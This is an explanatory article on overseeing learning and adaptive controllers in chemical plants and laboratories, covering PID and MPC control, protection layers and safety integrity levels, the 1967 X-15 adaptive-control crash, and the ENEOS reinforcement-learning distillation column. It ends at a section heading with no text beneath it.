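# Oversight of self-optimizing controllers in automated factories and laboratories

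## How plants and laboratories are controlled, and where learning enters

A self-optimizing controller uses data to change its own parameters, its targets or the next experiment it runs. Such controllers run distillation columns and cooling systems, tune particle accelerators, and direct self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. Overseeing one means knowing what it may change, having grounds to trust it before it goes into service, and being able to stop it afterwards. Both the controllers and their oversight build on ordinary process control, which is far older than machine learning. The example of a single heated tank is enough to explain most of it.

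### One tank and its loop

A feedback loop can keep a tank of liquid at 80 °C. A valve controls how much steam flows through a jacket around the tank, and a sensor measures the liquid's temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the target value, called the setpoint. The difference between the two is the error. The controller moves the valve to reduce the error, the temperature responds, and the cycle repeats.

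The simplest controller opens the valve in proportion to the error. Suppose the room is at 20 °C and each 1% of valve opening eventually warms the tank by 1.5 °C, so holding 80 °C takes a 40% opening. A controller that opens the valve 4% per degree of error cannot hold 80 °C, because at that temperature the error is zero and the valve would be shut. The tank settles at about 71 °C, where the remaining error keeps the valve roughly a third open. Tripling the response brings the tank to about 77 °C, but a strong response combined with a slow sensor can make the temperature swing.

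The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the workhorse of industry, adds two terms to cure this:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

In this equation, u is the valve opening and e is the error. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so it eventually supplies the 40% that the proportional term could not. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings. Tuning the controller means choosing its gains, the three constants K. Many loops omit the derivative term and are called PI controllers. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant with eight PI controllers, in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. When they changed the setpoints, the loops took 8 to 33 minutes to settle, and some overshot by as much as 20% of the change.

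The PID formula above has no term for a safety limit, such as a maximum reactor temperature of 95 °C. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that PID control can account for such a limit only indirectly, through careful tuning.

Model predictive control (MPC) puts the limit in. At each step the controller takes the current measurements and uses a model of the process to predict what various sequences of valve movements would do. It then solves for the sequence that minimizes

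Σ (predicted temperature − setpoint)² + r · (valve opening − steady opening)²

over the next N steps, subject to the stated limits on temperature and valve. The weight r says how much valve effort matters. The controller applies only the first movement in the sequence, measures again and solves the whole problem afresh. For one tank this is overkill. It earns its keep when ten tanks share a boiler and opening one valve starves the others. Its limits are only as good as its model, though: if the model underestimates how fast the tank heats, the predicted temperature stays below 95 °C while the real one does not.

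A person or another system still has to choose the 80 °C target. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual hierarchy. Every few hours or days, an optimizer at the top uses prices and a plant model to calculate the most profitable steady operating point. An MPC layer steers the plant towards that point, and PID loops carry out the MPC layer's instructions within seconds. Learned components can enter at every level, either as a model that the controller uses or as a replacement for the controller.

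### The layers around the controller

If the steam valve sticks open, the liquid boils and the pressure climbs. The basic process control system, which runs the plant in normal operation, may itself have failed, so engineers add other protections. An alarm alerts an operator, who can shut off the steam by hand. An interlock, an automatic rule that blocks or forces an action under a stated condition, can keep the steam valve closed while the tank is empty. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensor, logic and valve, cuts off the steam when the temperature crosses a limit. The last of these is a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens under pressure and needs neither electricity nor software. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces a longer list from the process industry's safety standard, which extends to the surrounding community's emergency services.

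Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between interlocks and trips. An interlock prevents a control action that might start a hazard, and it resets itself. A trip acts once the hazard has begun, takes the equipment to a safe state, and should normally stay tripped until a person resets it. In everyday plant language, "interlock" covers both.

Layer of protection analysis roughly estimates how often an accident will get past all these layers by multiplying the frequency of the initial failure by the probability that each remaining layer fails. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides, gives typical figures: a control loop fails about once in ten years, an operator fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten, and a relief valve in clean service fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then rupture 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,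 or once in 10,000 years. The slides' target for an accident that kills one person is once in 100,000 years, so the tank needs one more layer that cuts the risk at least tenfold.

The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm reads the controller's own thermometer and that thermometer sticks at 75 °C, the controller keeps adding steam, no alarm sounds, and the operator can't be counted as a layer of protection. A rupture is then expected once in 1,000 years, and the missing layer has to cut the risk a hundredfold. Kenexis reaches the same hundredfold requirement for an overpressured distillation column, after giving no credit to the operator or to an interlock inside the ordinary control system. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) counts the ordinary control system as a protective layer only if it did not help start the problem.

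Kenexis allows the one-in-ten failure rate for an operator only where there is an alarm, the control room is always staffed, the operator is trained, and there are about 20 minutes to act. HSE accepts one in a hundred at best, and only after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Human supervision of a fast process can therefore easily count for no risk reduction in these calculations.

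Safeguards can lose their independence even when no learning software is involved. *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's major-hazard regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, traces a 2005 fuel depot explosion to a tank that was filling with petrol overnight. The tank's level gauge stuck at 03:05. Three alarms set at successively higher levels all depended on that gauge, so they amounted to one layer of protection, and none of them sounded. The control room staff habitually relied on alarms. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because routine testing had left its test lever loose. The lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor's staff had not fitted one, apparently because they thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

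### Safety integrity levels

A safety instrumented function is one job that a safety instrumented system performs, from sensor through logic to valve, such as shutting off the steam if the tank passes 95 °C. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how rarely they may fail dangerously.

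Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the standard's two scales. If the plant needs the safety function no more than once a year, the scale is the function's average probability of failing when needed. If the plant needs it more often, or it works continuously to keep the equipment safe, the scale is the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

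| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's missing layer is thus a SIL 1 function if the alarm has its own thermometer, and a SIL 2 function otherwise. A low-demand function may go unused for years, so its rating depends on regular proof tests that reveal hidden faults.

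The upper limit of the hourly SIL 1 band is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. HSE does not let a plant claim a lower rate for an ordinary control system. A plant that relies on a lower rate must treat its control system as a safety system. Learning software mostly goes into the ordinary control system or on top of it, where designers already assume that things will go wrong.

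### What learning software may change

Learning software could adjust the gains of the heated tank's controller, for instance to compensate as scale builds up in the jacket. It could instead change the setpoint, for example to 82 °C when steam is cheap. If the tank is a laboratory reactor, the software could also choose the temperature and duration of the next experiment.

Bad gains make the tank swing around an approved target, while a bad setpoint makes even a well-tuned loop hold the tank at the wrong one. Experiments carry a different risk because nobody knows how they will turn out, which is partly why they are worth running. Gains and setpoints are also sometimes grouped together in practice. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* puts both in a single list of PID parameters, so an engineer who lets software "adjust the PID parameters"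 ought to say which ones.

Two methods of learning recur in this field. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and a numerical reward. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, describe the standard setting: an agent (the learning software) observes the state of its environment (here the tank), takes an action and receives a reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the tank, the reward might be minus the squared temperature error, minus the cost of steam. Everything the designers care about has to be in the reward or in a separate constraint. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in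 *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that the usual constrained version of the method keeps within limits only on average, which is typically not enough for engineering. For example, a tank can average 80 °C over a night and still spend part of it at 97 °C.

Bayesian optimization suits problems where each trial is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the trials so far, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried setting. A scoring rule then picks the next trial. One common rule adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction. If the model predicts a yield of 71% at 80 °C, give or take 1, and 69% at 88 °C, give or take 4, the scores are 73 and 77, and the next run is at 88 °C. The method favors untried conditions, which makes it efficient but is also the main reason to limit the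 settings it can try. Bloor and colleagues consider it suitable for choosing setpoints when the process settles much faster than prices change, because each choice then has no effect on later ones. When the two change at similar speeds, each action affects later options, and they use reinforcement learning instead.

### When the changes happen

Himmel and colleagues distinguish learning before the controller runs, between runs, and during a run. For oversight, it also matters whether anyone checks the result before it reaches the equipment. A frozen policy is a learned control rule that does not change once it is in service. A retrained controller changes at intervals, and each new version goes through approval again. Online learning changes the controller while it is running the real equipment, with no approval between changes. Updating between batches counts as retraining only if someone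 reviews the update; a laboratory that refits its model after every run and starts the next run automatically is learning online.

| The tank's software changes | Trained, then frozen | Retrained and re-approved | Learning online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller gains | Software finds gains on a simulated tank; engineers test them and lock them in | Each spring the software proposes new gains from the past year's data; engineers test them before use | The gains shift every minute in response to recent errors |
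| Setpoint | A fixed learned rule turns steam price and feed quality into a temperature | Engineers refit the rule every quarter and approve the new version | The rule itself changes as each hour's profit comes in |
| Next experiment | A model trained on old batches ranks the new recipes; new results do not alter it | After 50 batches, chemists refit the model and approve the next 50 | Each result updates the model, which picks the next batch at once |

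In the frozen column, the setpoint still changes, but the rule that changes it is fixed. An engineer can therefore test the rule on a thousand combinations of price and quality today and expect the same setpoints next year. A fixed rule can also change a controller's gains. Bloor and colleagues describe work by McClement and colleagues, who trained software offline on many simulated processes so that it could quickly tune controllers on new plants. This tuner is frozen if its own parameters stay fixed in service, even though it changes the gains of the controllers it tunes.

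Other systems keep learning after their initial training. In another study covered by the same survey, Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy for a biological batch process extensively on an approximate model, then let it continue learning on the true process. The resulting policy outperformed nonlinear MPC. However, tests run after the first stage would have evaluated the policy only as it was before this further learning changed it.

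### Why a changing controller is hard to verify

Verifying a controller provides evidence about the version tested. Suppose an engineer tests the tank's controller on Monday with one set of gains. If the software updates the gains every minute, it will have made 1,440 changes by the same time on Tuesday, and nobody will have tested the version then running the tank. For protective systems, HSE asks plants to prevent unauthorized modifications, have competent people make the authorized ones, and verify safety afterwards. It counts parameter settings as part of the software. Ordinary control systems also need change control, but a review board cannot meet every minute to approve an update. In guidance written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE describes any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and says it needs its own risk assessment.

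Operating experience is hard to use as evidence for the same reason. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. A company with 34 identical tanks could collect those hours in one year. But controllers that learn online will not stay identical, since each adapts to its own tank, and the hours one logged before its latest change belong, strictly, to a different controller. A frozen policy can accumulate this kind of record, as can each version of a retrained policy.

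A frozen policy can become outdated because the plant changes. Himmel and colleagues list fouling, ageing equipment and design modifications among the reasons why historical data stop describing a plant. This mismatch is the best argument for letting the policy learn. Retraining at intervals limits the mismatch and still leaves a fixed policy to test.

Engineers can instead verify a controller's limits and let it choose its settings within them. They can confine the gains to a tested range, confine the setpoint, or add a safety filter, which checks each command and alters or blocks those it predicts to be unsafe. Even within such limits, switching among gains that are each stable can still make a loop unstable. Vyas and Mercangöz allow reactor setpoints between 325 and 340 K, below the 348 K at which a protective interlock stops the heating, but they warn that the permitted range does not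 guarantee a safe path between two permitted values.

The independent layers are easier to verify because they do not learn, so a test of the tank's steam cut-off stays valid however the controller changes. But the controller can still undermine the calculation behind these layers, which assumed they would be needed once in ten years. Suppose the optimizer finds that yield rises with temperature and pushes the tank into its cut-off once a month. Demands on the protection then rise 120-fold. If every layer fails as often per demand as before, a rupture once expected every 100,000 years is now expected about every 800 years. Twelve demands a year is also too many for the low-demand scale on which the cut-off's SIL 1 rating was based.

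## The X-15 crash of 1967 and the first self-tuning controllers

Some of the earliest controllers to learn online flew aircraft. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It dropped from under the wing of a B-52, climbed to the edge of space and glided home, all in about 12 minutes. The pressure of the airstream ranged from almost zero to 90 kilopascals. A tail movement that had no effect at the top of the climb could throw the aircraft about lower down, so no single controller gain was ideal for the whole flight. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot could select the gains. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell system that changed its own gain in flight.

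### A gain at the edge of oscillation

The MH-96 used a simple model of how the aircraft should respond to convert the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference between the two rates by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model closely, but the loop becomes unstable above a critical value that depends on the airstream. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 found that value without measuring the airstream. The controller raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

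Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), express the test as

y = |filtered command| − threshold

The filter passes only the frequency band where the designers expected instability to appear. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

The system flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about as good as the fixed-gain system in thick air and better during re-entry, where its high gain damped the aircraft's swings before the air loads built up. Its designers also didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance.

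However, the size of an oscillation is only an indirect sign of how close a loop is to instability, so the MH-96 sometimes set the gain too low and sometimes too high. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise all added to the filtered signal, which lowered the gain even when the loop was not close to instability. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the automatic control so badly that the pilot switched to steering by hand with the small rockets that the X-15 used in near-vacuum.

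The opposite error, too high a gain, was more dangerous. Slack in the control linkage could hide the oscillation, and so could a large command, which drove the electronics to their limits, where a small ripple no longer shows. The gain then kept rising past its critical value. The tail surfaces, which could move no faster than 26 degrees a second, fell behind the commands, and the oscillation sustained itself. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll and the pitch loop was using all their movement.

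### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct Major Michael Adams's last flight to the second. His X-15 dropped away from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 27 km, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc. Nobody had used the probe on a high-altitude flight before, and management had not required environmental tests because the equipment did not count as flight-critical. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights for the computer that supplied flight data and carried on with the planned experiments. When he deliberately rocked the wings, the aircraft rolled well beyond the intended angles, and the nose began to drift to the right. At 10:32:28 Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers.

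The aircraft reached its peak of 81 km pointing 15 degrees off course. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the steering rockets with a separate left-hand stick. His main instrument was in a special mode for precise tracking, and he seems to have responded as if it were in its normal mode. The drift resumed until the aircraft was descending at right angles to its flight path. The control room had no display of heading, and at 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams that he was a little high but in "real good shape". Adams radioed 36 seconds later that he was in a spin.

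After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin at 36 km, upside down and diving. According to NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams*, Adams still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But at 10:34:37 the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and swung the tail surfaces from stop to stop as fast as they could move. The gain did not come down as the air thickened. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft broke up under loads of more than 15 times gravity, killing Adams.

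The electrical fault came first, and the adaptive system then made matters worse twice. Barshi and colleagues judge that Adams had no reliable control while the arcing lasted, and they list among the contributing factors an adaptive gain design that let a failure of the system interfere with the pilot. They attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the oscillation that followed the spin. According to NASA's flight-test report, which describes the mechanism slightly differently, saturation removed damping and control, and the motions left over from the spin persisted until they exceeded the structure's limits.

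Accounts of the human factors differ more. The accident board attributed Adams's failure to notice the drift to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. It recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots, neither of which would have changed the controller. Barshi and colleagues find no evidence that disorientation affected the early part of the flight, and they give more weight to what the ground team already knew. Telemetry became erratic when the arcing began, and an engineer reported a control problem during the wing-rocking. If the ground team had aborted the flight then, the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable.

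Adams could also have switched the MH-96 off. He was supposed to do so when he took the left-hand stick, and Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the limit cycle. But he had to remember the step while already coping with several malfunctions. An interlock on the stick could have switched the controller off automatically.

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. They had no recorded flight data, so they represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and spun, and its adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. The wing-rocking stayed within its normal range, though, and the aircraft never recovered from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller that adds an adaptive correction to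 fixed gains calculated for ten points along the flight path. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure.

From this they concluded that modern controllers would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. One simulated path and one type of failure cannot support that conclusion, especially since the new controller was designed for this type of failure and Adams may have faced a different one. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), their later article, is more careful and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

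### The second loop

An adaptive controller contains two feedback loops. One controls the process, and the other, usually slower, changes the gains of the first. Either can become unstable. The MIT rule, a simple adaptation law from the 1950s, shows how. *The Theory of Fast and Robust Adaptation* (2010), a set of lecture slides, places it among the schemes that engineers devised for autopilots when fixed gains could not cover every height and speed. The rule is

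dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the adjustable gain, e is the difference between the measured output and the output of a model that behaves as the designer wants, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces e².

In the heated tank, let the valve opening be θ times the requested rise above room temperature. If each 1% of opening warms the tank by 1.5 °C, θ should be 0.67. If scale in the steam jacket then cuts that warming to 1.2 °C, a request for 60 degrees yields only 48, and e is −12. A larger θ would warm the tank, so the rule increases θ until it reaches 0.83 and the tank is again 60 degrees above room temperature.

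The trouble lies in the strength of this correction. Both the effect of θ on the temperature and the term ∂e/∂θ are proportional to the requested rise r. The strength of the second loop is therefore g = γ · k · r², where k is the warming per 1% of valve opening and γ has absorbed the constants. If the tank responds with a lag of 10 minutes and its thermometer with a lag of 1 minute, the adaptation is stable only while

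g < 1/10 + 1/1 = 1.1 per minute

An engineer tests the adaptation on a 30-degree rise, where g = 0.4, and finds it stable. On a 60-degree rise, g is 1.6 and the temperature swings more and more widely, even though nobody has changed the software.

### A proof and its counterexample

By about 1980 theorists had adaptation laws with proofs of stability. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little it took to break them. Their best-known example starts with a very simple process, in which u is the command, y the output and time is in seconds:

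dy/dt = −y + 2u

The designer wants the output to follow a faster model, dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the request. A controller u = k₁r − k₂y achieves this exactly when k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1. The designer does not know those values, so the controller starts elsewhere and adapts, with e = y − yₘ:

dk₁/dt = −γ · e · r  and  dk₂/dt = γ · e · y

The proof combines the squared error and the squared errors in the gains into one quantity:

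V = e² + (2/γ) · [(k₁ − 1.5)² + (k₂ − 1)²]

If we differentiate V and substitute the equations above, every term but one cancels, leaving dV/dt = −6e². V can never increase, so the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded request the error goes to zero.

The real system may include a component that the designer left out of the model, such as a valve that takes a fraction of a second to respond. Rohrs and colleagues represented such a component with the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which leaves slow signals almost unchanged. It has little effect on a fixed controller with k₂ = 1. But the original loop was stable at any positive k₂, and with this component it becomes unstable once k₂ exceeds about 17. The terms in dV/dt also no longer cancel, so the proof doesn't guarantee that k₂ stays below 17.

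A little sensor noise is enough to push it there. If the request is zero, the model output is also zero, so e = y and the second law becomes dk₂/dt = γy². Because y² is never negative, k₂ can only rise. With γ = 1 and a fast ripple of 0.1 (root mean square) on the measurement, k₂ rises by 0.01 a second and goes from 1 to 17 in about 27 minutes, and the output looks normal for most of that time.

A command that oscillates at the wrong frequency has the same effect, even without noise. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the extra lag makes the output move exactly opposite to the command. The adaptation law raises k₁ to strengthen the response, but this amplifies the movement in the wrong direction, and both gains climb.

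The result caused so much argument that the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), appeared with a commentary by the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström. The result does not apply to every adaptive loop. The data tend to hold the gains near sensible values if the request keeps varying slowly, at frequencies where the simple model is accurate, and the adaptation is also slow. But Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that the slow drift of the gains is an instability that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not have. Testing the controller with its gains held fixed would not reveal it.

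### Self-tuning regulators and bursting

Plants mostly adopted a different kind of adaptive controller. In 1973 Åström and Björn Wittenmark, at Lund, described the self-tuning regulator, which at each step fits a small model to recent data, calculates gains to suit that model, and uses them. Engineers tried such regulators on paper machines and in ore crushing, and by the early 1980s the Swedish company ASEA was selling one, the Novatune.

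A process plant is an awkward place to learn, because its operators want nothing to happen. Suppose a self-tuning regulator holds the heated tank at 80 °C and adjusts the valve once a minute around its usual 40% opening. The regulator fits the model

next temperature deviation = a · (present deviation) + b · (valve adjustment)

The true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.15. The regulator is set to leave 30% of any deviation after a minute, so it closes the valve by K = (a − 0.3)/b percent per degree above target. With correct estimates of a and b, K is 4.

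During a quiet night the valve adjustment is always −4 times the deviation, so only the combination a − 4b, which equals 0.3, can be estimated from the data. The pairs a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and a = 0.5, b = 0.05 both fit as well as the true values. Data from the last setpoint change could be used to distinguish them, but estimators usually discount old data so that they can follow a changing plant. At a discount of 2% a minute, those data have less than 3% of their original weight after three hours.

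Noise can now move the estimates freely among the pairs that fit. As long as they fit exactly, K stays at 4 and the problem goes unnoticed. But suppose b has drifted down to 0.002. The matching value of a is 0.308, and if noise makes the estimate 0.328 instead, K jumps to 14. The real tank then multiplies each deviation by 0.9 − 0.15 × 14 = −1.2, so the temperature swings to alternate sides of 80 °C, and each swing is 20% larger than the last. These swings give the estimator excellent data, so it soon recovers the true a and b. K returns to 4 and the temperature settles until the estimates drift again and the cycle repeats.

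Control engineers call this bursting. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed it in several widely used estimation algorithms. The missing ingredient is persistent excitation, which means that the data keep varying in enough independent ways. If φ is the pair (deviation, valve adjustment), there must be some fixed α > 0 such that, over every window of a given length,

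Σ φφᵀ ≥ α · I

The sum must contain at least α of information in every direction. When the valve adjustment is always −4 times the deviation, the sum contains no information in one direction. Noise can cause bursting, but so can deterministic mechanisms, which Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* distinguishes from stochastic ones.

### Supervising the adaptation

Engineers responded by adding rules about when and how far a controller may adapt. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is smaller than the expected noise. The ripple in Rohrs's example peaks at about 0.14 if it is a sine wave, so a dead zone of 0.15 would stop the upward creep of k₂. However, real errors below 0.15 then go uncorrected, and a larger disturbance than expected makes k₂ creep upward again.

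Bounds on the parameters are cruder and harder to defeat. A cap of 10 on k₂ keeps it well below 17, but choosing the cap requires enough knowledge of the neglected lag. Switching among stable gains is also risky, so the cap usually needs to be combined with a limit on how fast the gain can change.

The direct remedy for bursting is to freeze the estimates and stop discounting old data when the data are uninformative, for example when the smallest eigenvalue of Σ φφᵀ falls below a threshold. Some engineers instead add small test movements to the valve, which keep the estimates accurate but make the product slightly less consistent. Adaptation should also stop when a valve is fully open or an electronic signal has reached its limit, because the response then no longer reflects the command. The MH-96 kept raising its gain in that condition.

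The last resort is a monitor that switches the process to a fallback controller with fixed, tested gains. The monitor must use evidence that the adaptation does not depend on. In the MH-96, saturation hid the oscillation that should have brought the gain down. The monitor must also switch while the fixed gains can still recover the process, and it makes sense for the fallback to stay in place, as a safety trip does, until a person has found out what went wrong.

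Foxboro's EXACT controller brought several of these rules to ordinary plants in 1984. It did not change its PID settings until the error exceeded a preset noise band. Then it measured the height and spacing of the error peaks that followed, retuned itself, and kept the new settings within a chosen factor of the original ones.

Åström and Tore Hägglund proposed something more conservative in the same year. Their relay tuner works only when an operator asks for it. It replaces the controller for a few minutes with a switch that moves the valve, say, 5% either way, and the tank settles into a small, steady oscillation. If the temperature swings by 0.5 °C either way, the critical gain is about

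4 × 5 / (π × 0.5) ≈ 13% per degree

A standard rule sets the working gain at a little under half the critical gain, and it stays there until someone asks for another test. The MH-96 had also searched for the critical gain by provoking an oscillation. The relay tuner does this once, with a person watching, and leaves a fixed controller that engineers can test.

### What the later proofs guarantee

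From the 1980s onwards, theorists proved that adaptive laws with dead zones, bounds or similar changes keep every signal bounded despite disturbances and neglected dynamics. These proofs typically require that the disturbances are bounded, that the neglected dynamics are small enough, and that the designer knows the direction in which the command moves the output. The second condition was the weak point because, according to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, finding margins that an engineer could calculate and use remained an open problem long after the basic theory was in place.

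Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, solved this problem for one class of systems. Their adaptive law uses projection, which stops a parameter from leaving a permitted region. While the parameter is on the boundary of that region, the loop behaves like a linear system, so they can analyse it as one. The proof requires a linear, time-invariant plant whose states can all be measured.

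Boundedness is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Many of the theorems limit only the average squared error over a long period. Suppose the tank's temperature bursts once a week, spending ten minutes 15 °C away from its setpoint and the remaining 10,070 minutes exactly at it. The root-mean-square error for the week is less than half a degree, even though the tank may have reached 95 °C during those ten minutes.

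The assumptions fit some plants better than others. A distillation column responds differently at high and low throughput, its trays foul, and its operators measure composition at most at a few points. An engineer can still use adaptive control there, but the proof does not cover the column, so the evidence for safety has to come from the bounds, the fallback and the independent protective layers.

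## The ENEOS butadiene column: a learned controller in a chemical plant since 2022

In January 2022 a reinforcement-learning controller took over two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it was still operating them in 2026. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until the business became ENEOS Materials that April. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, supplied the controller. Yokogawa (2023) describes the column as the world's first case of a plant formally adopting reinforcement learning for direct control. Since no stability proof covers such a column, the case for the controller depends on how the companies tested it, the systems around it and how it has behaved.

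### Two valves and a level

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances it has to be separated from, so small disturbances can spoil the product. The column runs on steam and a varying supply of waste heat from other processes. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbs it further. The plant had tried and failed to automate the two valves with its ordinary and model-based controllers. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, says that operators adjusted both valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

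Sakura's team chose this job because ordinary control had failed at it, and kept PID loops where they worked. The learned controller therefore took over work that people had been doing. It sets the valves directly rather than through a PID loop.

### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm in 2018 and called it factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Its core is dynamic policy programming. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) applied FKDPP to a model of a different chemical plant.

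Reinforcement learning with few samples can lurch from one policy to a very different one. Dynamic policy programming makes such jumps expensive. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, sets out the method. At each step the learner receives its reward minus a penalty:

(1/η) · log[π(a|s) / π̄(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, π̄ is the old policy, and a small η heavily penalizes changes from the old policy. The best new policy multiplies each old probability by exp(η · Q), where Q is the expected total reward after that action, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

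Suppose the old policy is equally likely to close a valve slightly, leave it or open it slightly, and the expected rewards are 10, 11 and 12. A greedy learner would switch to opening the valve every time. With η = 0.1, the new probabilities are 30%, 33% and 37%. After ten updates on the same evidence, the probability of opening rises to 67%.

In practice the algorithm stores a preference Ψ for each action in each state and updates it by

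new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r + γ · M(s′) − M(s)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and M is the average preference in a state, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. An action gains preference when its reward and discounted prospects beat the current average.

A column's measurements vary continuously, so no table can hold every state. The kernel part stores some past samples and estimates Ψ for a new state and action from their similarity to those samples. It adds a sample only if the stored ones represent it poorly. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, Cui calculated that a regular grid would need 1.2 million functions, while the kernel methods used fewer than 200.

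The factorial part splits up the action space to reduce the number of actions to consider. If each of ten valves can move in five ways, there are nearly 10 million combinations, but only 50 single-valve moves. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) combined this kind of split with a faster kernel approximation. On a commercial plant simulator, their policy performed about as well as advanced model-based control.

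There is a convergence proof for the basic method. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) shows that after k rounds of exact calculation the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2γ(4V + log(L)/η) / [(1 − γ)²(k + 1)]

where V bounds the total reward and L is the number of actions. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by a Yokogawa vice president, says that FKDPP needed about 30 learning trials for the column. If each trial counts as a round and γ is 0.95, as in Cui's experiments, the bound is at least 98V. No policy can fall short by more than 2V, so the theorem says nothing useful about a policy trained this briefly.

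The kernel method had already learned on real equipment. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used a training rig in which water flows down through three tanks. The software moved the inlet valve every two seconds to keep the lowest tank 30% full. After 30 trials of 200 moves each, which took about four hours, it stabilized the level in 82 seconds, while a PID controller took 208 seconds. The PID controller was more accurate once the level had settled, averaging 29.96% compared with the software's 31.36%. When the software received one set of readings per move instead of four, it could not hold the level reliably.

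Each of those trials began by emptying the lowest tank. Operators can't empty a production column 30 times to train a controller, so the ENEOS policy was trained on a simulator.

### From simulator to closed loop

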